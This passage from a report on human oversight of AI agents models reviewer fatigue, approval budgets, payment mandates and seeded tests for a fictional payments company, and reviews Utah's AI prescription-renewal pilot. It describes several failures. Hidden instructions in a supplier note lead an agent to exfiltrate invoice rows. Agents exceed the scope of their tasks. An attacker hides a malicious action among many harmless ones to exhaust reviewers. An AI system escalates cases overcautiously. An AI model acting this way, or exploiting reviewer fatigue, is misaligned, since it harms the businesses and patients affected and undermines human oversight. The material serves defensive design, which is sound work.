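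These doctors are experts making real decisions about patients, so they are a good comparison for the reviewer of an agent that renews prescriptions. However, the doctors get alerts about orders they have just written and may want to defend, while the agent's reviewer has to question somebody else's order and knows less about the reason for it. This difference could make the reviewer more or less careful.

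People don't ignore every browser warning. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed over 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Users clicked through between 7% and 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked through 33% of warnings about a site's encryption certificate in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Certificate warnings are often false alarms. The two browsers presented them differently and had different users, so frequency was not the only cause of the variation.

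A browser warning, like an agent's prompt, interrupts something the user wants to do. But most people rarely see malware warnings, and these warnings state plainly that the site is dangerous. The low click-through rates are therefore more relevant to a few well-justified approval requests a week than to a stream of permission prompts.

### Approving more and interrupting more

Some evidence suggests that users who stop reading prompts still supervise the agent. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users seldom need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and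 step in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible and fits other observations of developers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also supervise agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. Supervision can also improve outcomes. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested manipulative website designs, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised an agent. They often stopped the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. But eight of them described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly.

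The interruption figures don't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reports the same data, 32% of interruptions were to give missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had enough help already or had changed their minds. The study also doesn't count dangerous actions that nobody interrupted, so we can't calculate a miss rate from it.

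Interrupting an agent also works only if the harm takes time. PocketOS's database was gone in nine seconds, and a bank transfer may be irreversible as soon as it is sent. A person watching the payments agent could usefully stop a burst of wrong payments after the first few, but could seldom stop a lone wrong payment.

### What miss rate to assume

No study gives a miss rate for people reviewing 5, 50 and 500 prompts a day, so the table contains planning assumptions that we judged from the evidence above. A company should replace them with measurements of its own reviewers as soon as it can.

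| Prompts a day for one person | Miss rate to assume | Plausible range | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 15% to 85% | Radiologists missed 12% to 30% of cancers, Yan's participants allowed 40% of overreach, and Anthropic's testers missed 83% early in a session |
| 50 | 90% | 50% to 97% | Anthropic's testers missed 86% overall and 95% after 50 prompts |
| 500 | 100% | 80% to 100% | No direct measurement, but the 95% is unlikely to improve with ten times as many prompts |

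The range at five prompts a day is very wide because the miss rate depends so much on the reviewer and the task. An accountant with time, access to the supplier's records and responsibility for the money might miss 15%. Someone who gets the same five prompts in the middle of other work, and can't tell from them what the action will do, might miss 85%. The optimistic end of the range at 50 a day assumes that checking is the reviewer's job. Fifty prompts spread over a working day may also be less tiring than the prompts Anthropic's testers answered within a session.

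At 500 approval prompts a day, the company should not count the person as a protection layer. The person might catch some dangerous calls, but even catching one in twenty would be too small a reduction to help meet a target and too uncertain to rely on. An eight-hour day allows 58 seconds per prompt, so the company can't solve this by arguing that the person has enough time to read them.

The share of prompts that are dangerous matters, as well as the total number of prompts. If the payments company sent a reviewer five randomly chosen payments a day, that reviewer would see a dangerous one about every five and a half years. A reviewer working through the classifier's queue of about eight a day sees one every six days. The second reviewer should do better because they are regularly reminded that the danger is real, so it is safer to assume the pessimistic end of the range for the first.

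If the reviewer misses 50% of the 61 dangerous payments that the classifier stops each year, about 30 go out. The classifier misses another 12.4, which brings the total to 43. The total would be 22 with a 15% miss rate and 64 with an 85% miss rate. The company's target is one, and even a perfect reviewer would leave 12.4, because they review only the payments that the classifier stops.

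## Deciding what people approve and how it is shown to them

Reviewers who get fewer prompts have a better chance of catching the dangerous ones, so a company should limit prompts to the number its reviewers can check carefully each day. Suppose a careful review of a payment takes ten minutes, including checking the supplier's records and sometimes making a phone call, and the accounts clerk has 100 minutes a day for reviews. The clerk can then review ten payments a day, and limits, fixed rules and the classifier have to protect the other 1,990.

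### Spending the budget

The company can choose what to review by asking how much loss one review could prevent:

**value of a review = share of these calls that are dangerous × loss per dangerous call**

The table uses the company's earlier figures and assumes a reviewer who misses nothing.

| What the person reviews | Number a year | Share dangerous | Loss per dangerous call | Value of one review |
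|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any payment to an established account | 720,000 | 1 in 31,000 | $8,000 | $0.26 |
| Any payment to new bank details | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | $8,000 | $40 |
| A payment that the classifier flagged | 3,000 | 1 in 49 | $8,000 | $160 |
| A change of bank details | 1,000 | 1 in 200 | $80,000 | $400 |
| An increase in the approval limit | 10 | 1 in 500 | $2 million | $4,000 |

Reviewing a change of bank details is worth ten times as much as reviewing one payment to the new account, because it protects all ten payments that follow. Once a clerk has confirmed the change, reviewing each payment is worth much less than $40.

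Reviewing every large payment is a poor use of the budget. If payments above $50,000 average $80,000 and go wrong as rarely as other payments to established accounts, reviewing one saves about $2.60 on average. A person should still review the unusual ones, since a fraudster would probably ask for as much as possible.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Control rooms had this problem long before AI agents. An operator at a refinery gets alarms from thousands of sensors and can deal with only a few at a time. The two main references on the subject are the American standard ISA-18.2 and EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide known as EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists targets from ISA-18.2 and the guide's third edition:

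- Each operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average. More than two is poor.
- No ten-minute period should bring more than ten alarms. Above that rate the operator faces an alarm flood, which should last less than 1% of the time.
- About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

The average allows ten minutes per alarm because an operator needs about that long to assess the problem, correct it and see the plant recover. If far more than 5% of alarms are high priority, either the plant is grossly unsafe or someone has set the priorities incorrectly.

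HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm must have a defined response, and that the operator must have time to carry it out before the situation gets worse. Plants apply this through rationalisation, in which a team reviews the alarms and records why each one exists. An easier way to start is to fix the "bad actors", the few alarms that go off most often for no good reason.

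Many plants have fallen far short of these targets. HSE describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours before the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* cites 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift at an Esso plant, or about 12 a minute.

### From alarms to approval prompts

One alarm every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour day, is a ceiling for somebody whose whole job is watching the plant. It is weak evidence of how accurately people judge approvals. The planning assumption was a 90% miss rate at 50 approval prompts a day. A limit of about ten a day is therefore more sensible for a clerk with other work, although this is a judgement and no standard requires it.

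For every kind of approval prompt, the company should be able to say what would make the reviewer refuse and where the reviewer would find that information. If it can't, the prompt only collects clicks and the company should remove it. Prompts also have to arrive early enough for the reviewer to consider the request. A clerk who gets one ten minutes before an invoice is due will feel pressure to approve it.

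### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Asking a person about more actions can make a system less safe, at least in a model by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score and escalates those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, exceeds a capacity, *C*. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

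**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))**

Dangerous actions run without review if the guard escalates too little, but escalating too many harmless actions wears the reviewer out before the dangerous ones arrive. An extra prompt always helps with the action it concerns, since even a worn-out reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, but it makes the reviewer less reliable on later actions.

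| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real people, and he states that the result follows from this assumption. The test set has only 125 coding actions, which he labelled himself and weighted towards hard cases. He used three personas played by a language model to test how far reviewers agree about risk.

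The figures of 64% and 72% are not a good guide to anyone else's settings. In Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking, so the safest share may largely reflect how many actions deserved a review. By comparison, only 1 in 10,000 of the company's payments deserves a review.

The model's logic is still useful when dangerous actions are rare. With a capacity of 25, a reviewer who got all 2,000 payments would catch about 22% of the dangerous ones. A reviewer who got only the classifier's eight flags a day would stay fresh and catch every dangerous payment among them, which is 83% of the total. Both figures are probably too high, because Turan's model assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, and Anthropic's testers did worse than the model's minimum catch rate of 20%.

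An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard escalated 26%, the attack began to work only after about 100. A fraudster could try this on the payments company by first sending dozens of odd but harmless invoices. When the queue exceeds the budget, the extra payments should wait until the next day so the clerk never has to speed up.

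### Approving calls, batches, plans or mandates

The company can also reduce the number of prompts by asking people to approve something larger than one call. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found in a survey of agent systems that commercial products mostly ask people to approve single commands, and most prompts show only the raw command on one line. Each larger unit takes less attention to approve because the approver does not see every detail.

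| Unit | What the person decides | What the person doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Whether this payment goes out now | How the agent arrived at it, and what it adds up to with other payments |
| A batch | Whether a list of payments goes out | One wrong payment in a long list |
| A plan | Whether the agent may start a job in this way | The actual account numbers and amounts, and any later change of course |
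| A standing mandate | The limits for payments that don't exist yet | Every individual payment |

Approving actions in batches can give a false impression of oversight. If a clerk spends ten minutes approving a list of 200 payments, the log shows one approval that looks careful, but each payment got an average of three seconds. Batches work better when software has already compared the items with independent records and moved any that don't match to the top.

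People do engage with plans, since Claude Code's users reject them far more often than single requests. But they approve a plan before the agent has read the invoices, so the approval can't take account of instructions hidden in an invoice. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. As the agent works, the company should therefore check each call against the plan.

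An "always allow" button creates a mandate with no limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* warns that such approvals silently widen what the agent may do. Creating mandates automatically from past approvals would be just as risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or deadlines, so the software could turn a reviewer's carelessness into a permanent rule.

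### Payment mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is an attempt to give mandates precise limits. It is meant mainly for shopping. Google has donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards such as passkeys, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, the specification for version 0.2, describes how an agent can buy something while the user is away:

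1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate with the user's conditions, such as a budget, a list of shops and the acceptable items.
2. A trusted screen, which runs on ordinary code with no language model, shows the mandate to the user. The user approves it, and the screen adds a digital signature.
3. The agent finds a suitable purchase and signs a "closed" mandate for exactly that purchase.
4. The shop and the payment companies use ordinary code to check that the closed mandate meets the conditions in the open one.

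If the shop is unsure whether it can meet the user's needs, it can require the user to return to confirm. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and one in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts an hour. The agent may use an open mandate for a second purchase only after receiving a rejection for the first.

The payments company could copy the idea behind AP2 but probably couldn't adopt the protocol itself. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that version 0.2 is a pre-release, and AP2's documentation lists real-time bank transfers as future work. The company also needs mandates that cover many invoices. One such mandate might allow payments of up to $60,000 a month to the landlord's existing account until December. The payment system, not the agent, should keep the running total.

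Whoever signs this mandate approves every month's rent in one decision. If the landlord's account number is wrong in the mandate, every payment will go to the wrong account and still pass the check. A false invoice for $55,000 would also pass if it arrived before the real one.

### Tiers of oversight

Some agent platforms combine these units in tiers. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. It required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and it declined the riskiest tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so a person can change the details. IMDA recommends checkpoints for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or that cross a boundary the user has set.

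If the payments company required a person to approve every irreversible action, its staff would again get 2,000 prompts a day, because almost every bank transfer is hard to reverse.

### A test of what the prompt shows

A reviewer can read an approval prompt carefully and still approve something forbidden if the evidence is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary.

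The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions. The first prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details of the call. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps to state the consequence: the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor.

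| Prompt | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the benefit of arranging them into a statement is uncertain. After adjustment, the statement reduced approvals of forbidden actions by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 under both designs.

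Approvals of harmless actions also fell slightly with each addition, so some of the gain may come from people becoming more suspicious in general. Half of the prompts the volunteers saw deserved refusal, a far higher share than a payments clerk would see. All four designs would probably perform worse if dangerous actions were rare.

The stated consequence can be wrong. In a separate test, the software that works out these consequences missed or could not decide 13 of 120 violations. A reviewer who trusts a confidently worded summary might approve something they would have questioned in a plain log. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues therefore link each claim to the recorded events behind it and show where evidence is missing.

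They also build the statement from recorded events and never from the agent's own account. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a panel that shows the agent's reasoning, which could help a reviewer understand an odd request. For payments, the risk seems to outweigh this benefit, since an agent that has followed a fraudster's instructions may give a convincing reason for doing so. The guide's safer suggestions are a plain summary, a signal of how reversible the action is, and a pause if nobody answers. It also recommends a button for changing the details, but the payment system would then have to rerun all its checks on the new version.

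### Two approvers

Finance departments often require two people to approve a large transfer. As with two automatic checks, the benefit depends on how often both people miss the same dangerous payments. If each misses half of these payments, together they miss a quarter when their errors are independent, 38% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and nearly half when both rely only on the same convincing invoice.

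Knowing about another check can also make people less careful. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch, people looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had inspected the same boards. Late in the experiment, those who worked alone found 4.2 defects on average, compared with 3.3 for those who worked with the robot. A clerk who knows that a classifier and a colleague also check each payment might be less careful too.

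A second approver also takes up attention and causes more false alarms. If each person independently refuses 14% of harmless requests, as the volunteers did with the consequence statement, two people would stop 26% of them. At 500 prompts a day, two people who approve by reflex catch no more harmful requests than one person would.

The second person adds most when they have different evidence from the first and decide without knowing what the first decided. For example, one might phone the supplier while the other checks the contract. Requiring two people also protects against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, which one person can't do however careful they are. The company increases the approval limit only ten times a year, so it can easily have two people approve each increase.

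### Forced delays

A forced delay disables the approve button for several seconds so that people have time to read. A ten-second delay would add more than five hours a day for 2,000 daily prompts, but less than two minutes for ten. However, people can spend the delay looking at something else.

There is some evidence that slowing people down makes them less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs in which people had to decide before they saw an AI's advice, ask for the advice or wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the software explained its advice, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The company would do better to ask the clerk for a fact that the clerk can only get by doing the check, such as digits that the supplier reads out over the phone.

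### From 2,000 prompts a day to ten

The invented company can now decide which payments and changes reach a person.

| What reaches a person | Prompts a day | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Payments that the classifier flags | 4 | One clerk |
| Payments above $50,000 outside a mandate | 3 | One clerk |
| Changes to a supplier's bank details | 2.7 | One clerk, after phoning the supplier |
| New and renewed mandates | 0.3 | One manager |
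| Increases in the approval limit | 10 a year | Two managers, separately |

The classifier originally produced about eight flags a day. Suppose half came from a few suppliers with unusual but genuine invoices. These flags are the equivalent of a plant's bad actors, and the company stops them by giving the classifier the facts it lacked. Suppose also that 17 of the 20 daily payments above $50,000 are weekly payments to about 120 regular suppliers. Approving a yearly mandate for each supplier reduces the prompts for these payments from about 6,200 a year to 120.

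For a change of bank details, the clerk's screen might look like this.

| On the screen | Example |
|---|---|
| The original instruction, word for word | "Update supplier records from this week's post" |
| The exact change | Replace Hartley Packaging's account with one at another bank, last four digits hidden |
| The consequence | The next ten payments, about $80,000 in total, would go to an account the company has never paid |
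| The evidence | An email that arrived on Tuesday from an address the company had not seen before, with a link to open it |
| What is missing | The bank hasn't confirmed who owns the account |
| Whether it can be undone | Yes, until the first payment leaves in two days |
| What the clerk must do | Phone the number in the original contract and type in the last four digits that the supplier reads out |
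| If nobody answers | The change waits |

The payment system fills in every line from its own records. The clerk can't copy the last four digits from the screen, so typing them in correctly shows that the call took place.

How much this achieves depends on how many errors the clerk misses. Suppose the clerk misses 15% of the wrong bank details and 15% of the dangerous payments among the classifier's flags. About nine wrong payments a year then go out, compared with 22 when a person reviewed only the flags. The total rises to 28 with a 50% miss rate and 57 with an 85% miss rate, and all of these exceed the target of one. If the bank's confirmation of who owns the account works as a separate fixed rule and independently misses 10% of the remaining wrong payments, the total falls to 0.9 when the clerk misses 15% and 5.7 when the clerk misses 85%.

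The company also needs a way to notice when a clerk has stopped reading. Yu and colleagues suggest investigating long runs of approvals, but about 98% of the company's original flags were false, so even a perfect reviewer would often approve 50 in a row. Review time may be a better sign. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer for more complex actions. It also suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, which the company can do only if it trains more than one clerk for the job.

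## Extending the agent's authority in steps and testing the safeguards in use

The miss rates in the company's plan are still assumptions. The company can replace them with evidence by letting the agent make a few payments, watching the results and then allowing more. How quickly it can allow more depends on how much it can learn from a run of payments without errors, which is less than most people expect.

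### How much a clean record proves

If each payment has an independent chance *p* of being seriously wrong, the chance that *n* in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives

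**95% upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n***

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table shows what it means for a company that makes 730,000 payments a year.

| Clean payments in a row | Highest error rate still plausible | Wrong payments a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 8,760 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 730 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 73 |
| 730,000 (one year) | 1 in 243,000 | 3 |
| 2.2 million (three years) | 1 in 730,000 | 1 |

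The company's target is one wrong payment a year, so it would need three years without an error to show that it meets the target. An agent and safeguards that only just met the target would have a 5% chance of doing this. After one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the company would need 4.7 years of payments in total.

The rule also holds only if staff notice every failure. If they find only half of the wrong payments, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Errors with a shared cause also weaken the evidence, because 2,000 payments that rely on one supplier file test that file only once.

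### Littlewood and Strigini on the limits of testing

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London published an influential argument about these limits in *Communications of the ACM*. They were considering software for jobs such as flying airliners, which may be required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which we start with a belief about the failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. Someone who starts with no opinion and watches a system run without failure should give it only about a 50% chance of running for as long again. For payments, if every value of *p* seems equally likely at the start, then

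**chance that the next *m* payments are clean after *n* clean ones = (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1)**

After one clean year, the chance of another is about 50%. It takes nine clean years to raise it to 90%.

A more favourable starting belief produces more confidence, but most of that confidence comes from the belief and little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good engineering practice and calculations that combine the reliability of separate parts. They concluded that this evidence helps but isn't enough to show that a system meets the most demanding requirements.

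The payments company's target is much less strict, and three years of testing is possible in principle. But the record has to come from the same agent doing the same work, and developers now replace their models every few months.

### Why a model update partly resets the record

A new model may handle ordinary invoices as well as the old one but fail on a few that the old one got right. The old model's record is evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike. The record of the fixed rules and caps still applies because they don't depend on the model, although the new model may reach them in different ways.

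The company can recover part of the agent's track record by replaying old invoices. It runs the new model on last year's 730,000 invoices in a test copy of the payment system and compares the proposed payments with those that went out. If 1 in 1,000 differ, staff have 730 to examine, which takes about 120 hours at ten minutes each. The company should also replay a sample through the old model, since a model can give different answers to the same input.

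Replaying last year's invoices tests a new model only on invoices like those. If a payment last year was wrong and nobody noticed, a new model that repeats the mistake will pass. A replay also can't show how the agent reacts when a reply from the bank is lost, so the new version still needs a short period with less authority. Changes to the prompt or tools should be handled the same way.

### Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals

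In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. A 2024 law lets the state suspend particular rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products under supervision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. It lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more.

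A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or the pill bottle.
2. The system looks up the patient's latest prescription on Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer one with a different dose, a physician takes over.
3. The system asks about the illness, side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent tests.
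4. If the answers fit medical guidelines, the system approves the renewal for the pharmacy. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can tell that a renewal came from an AI and may send it to a physician. The list of about 190 permitted drugs excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring, according to a memo from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). These exclusions limit the damage an error can do before anyone reviews the renewal.

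The agreement then reduces physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5% to 10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases every quarter |

Two press accounts differ from the agreement. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement's figure is 250 patients overall. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample, but the agreement requires review of every decision in that phase.

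Requiring 250 reviews for each drug class is very different from requiring 250 overall. The drug list has at least nine classes, so 250 for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews before release. With 250 patients overall, perhaps only ten would take blood thinners, and ten cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

Even if the system made no seriously wrong decisions in phase one, that would show only that fewer than 1.2% of patients get one. A phase two with no such decisions would lower that limit to 0.24%. The agreement also lists benchmarks, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but doesn't give the scores the system must reach.

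Phase two suits prescriptions better than payments. A physician who discovers a wrong renewal the next day can phone the patient, who has probably taken only a pill or two, though with some drugs even that may be harmful. By then, the money from a wrong payment may be impossible to recover.

### Results and objections in Utah

The system went live around the start of 2026. In March, a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary criticised the limited evidence from before the launch and the lack of plans for an independent evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Doctronic's main evidence was a comparison with clinicians in 500 urgent-care cases, a different task from renewing long-term prescriptions.

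After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at most, but outside testers who tried to attack the system found possible weaknesses.

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members learned of the agreement only after the pilot had launched. They argued that each renewal requires clinical judgement, because a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

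The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Pilot* (2026), officials replied that physicians were still reviewing every renewal, that practising clinicians had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. They answered the concern about immediate danger well, but they didn't specify what evidence would justify reducing the review, beyond promising that the system would first have to show "consistent safety".

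In May, the state published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports:

- The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%.
- The system escalated the other 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

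When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of them found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure overstates the system's accuracy, because the second physician saw only cases where the first had hesitated. If a second physician had also reviewed the 91% of cases the first accepted, and had independently hesitated over 9% of them, both would have agreed with the system in only about 83% of all cases.

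However, physicians also disagree with each other. In slides for the board, the State of Utah reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as they agreed among themselves. This is encouraging for routine judgement but provides little evidence about rare, serious errors. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The results also can't show whether a reviewer would have noticed a dangerous recommendation.

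The state responded to criticism by beginning an independent evaluation and setting up a working group with the board. The May memo also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring extra questions, physician visits and current lab results for patients on blood thinners. The lab requirement fits poorly with the memo's assurance that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

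After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals now that physicians have found it too cautious. The pilot's record would then apply only partly to the tuned system, since the 91% agreement came from the more cautious version.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that by November the state had kept the pilot and dropped two drugs from the list (the state's slides mention one). Utah has also approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's system prescribes acne creams and gels. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before release and for the next 400 in weekly reviews after release, then review at least 10% of prescriptions each month. The shorter trial is reasonable because these drugs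 do less harm. Nolla consulted the licensing board first, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

Two other new pilots can't reduce human oversight without written approval from regulators. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes one of them, August AI, which renews existing prescriptions much as Doctronic does. Written approval is a better condition than a patient count alone if the regulator decides in advance what results to require.

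### Steps for the payments agent

The payments company can begin without risk by running the agent in shadow mode, where the agent proposes payments while staff continue to make them. In 50 days it would propose 100,000 payments, about ten of them dangerous. Ten cases would put the true demand rate between about 5 and 18 per 100,000. This estimate is rough, but it comes from the company's own invoices.

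The agent can then make small payments to established accounts. The rule of three shows how its authority could grow with its record:

**highest daily loss to expect = payments a day × average amount × 3/*n***

The company's target of one $8,000 loss a year works out to an average loss of about $22 a day. If the company starts with $100 invoices, it can let the agent pay 22 invoices a day after 300 clean payments, 220 a day after 3,000, and 2,200 a day after 30,000. At its normal volume and average invoice of $8,000, it would again need 2.2 million clean payments.

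A payment should count as clean only after the supplier has had time to complain. Fraudsters may ignore $100 invoices and wait until the limits rise, so a clean record at one limit is only partial evidence that payments will be safe at the next. The company therefore needs separate evidence that its own checks work before it lets the agent handle the full volume of payments.

### Seeded tests

Airports use software called threat image projection to test whether screeners notice rare dangers. It inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener stops the bag or lets it through, a message reveals that the weapon was not real. The airport learns how often screeners miss the inserted weapons, and screeners get practice with something they almost never encounter.

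Anthropic used the same idea in a test of 1,053 people, replacing one approval prompt with a dangerous command. The payments company could send its own system a false request to change a supplier's bank details, by email like a real one. The new account would belong to the company, and the phone number in the supplier's record would lead to a colleague. A hidden mark would make the final release step stop the payment, and if that failed, the money would only move between the company's own accounts. The classifier and the clerk must not have access to the mark.

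Testing with seeds takes far fewer cases than relying on a clean record because every seed is dangerous by design. The company's safeguards together must miss no more than 1 in 73 dangerous payments. By the rule of three, catching all of 219 seeds would show that they meet this limit, whereas a clean record would have to cover 2.2 million ordinary payments. Fewer seeds are enough for other purposes.

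| Purpose | Seeds needed |
|---|---|
| Show that the safeguards together miss fewer than 1 in 73 | 219, all caught |
| Estimate a miss rate of about 15% to within 5 percentage points | 196 |
| Estimate it to within 10 percentage points | 49 |
| Notice that a clerk's miss rate has risen from 15% to 50% | 10 a month, with an alarm at 4 misses |

The alarm in the last row would detect such a rise in 83% of months and give a false warning in 5%. Safeguards that only just met the target would miss about three of the 219 seeds on average, so they would probably fail that test, as with the clean record.

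Sending each seed through the whole chain also measures how often the checks fail together, which the company would otherwise have to learn from years of real errors. Regular seeds would reveal a disconnected classifier before it let through many dangerous payments.

Seeds are limited because they resemble only the dangers their designers thought of. In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger studied whether airports could use projected images to assess individual screeners. They recommended pooling a large amount of data and using a large, representative library of threats. The company should likewise base its seeds on real frauds and errors, and withhold some seeds from the people who tune the classifier.

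Seeds also take up the clerk's time. If the classifier flags 83% of the 219 seeds, the clerk has to handle about 182, which takes about 30 hours at ten minutes each. Spread over a year, those cases would use about 5% of a budget of ten prompts a day. Seeding would also make dangerous-looking cases about four times as common in the flagged queue, which should help the clerk stay alert, so the measured miss rate would apply only while the seeding continues.

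The damage to trust is harder to calculate. In 2020, the web-hosting company GoDaddy apologised to employees after testing them with a fake email that promised a holiday bonus. Clerks who feel tricked may resent their employer, and those who suspect a test may reject a real fraud without reporting it. The employer should tell staff that it uses seeds, reveal each one right after the decision, and avoid punishing individuals for a few misses. Clerks should report every rejection in the same way, even if they think it was a test.

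### Audits and control charts

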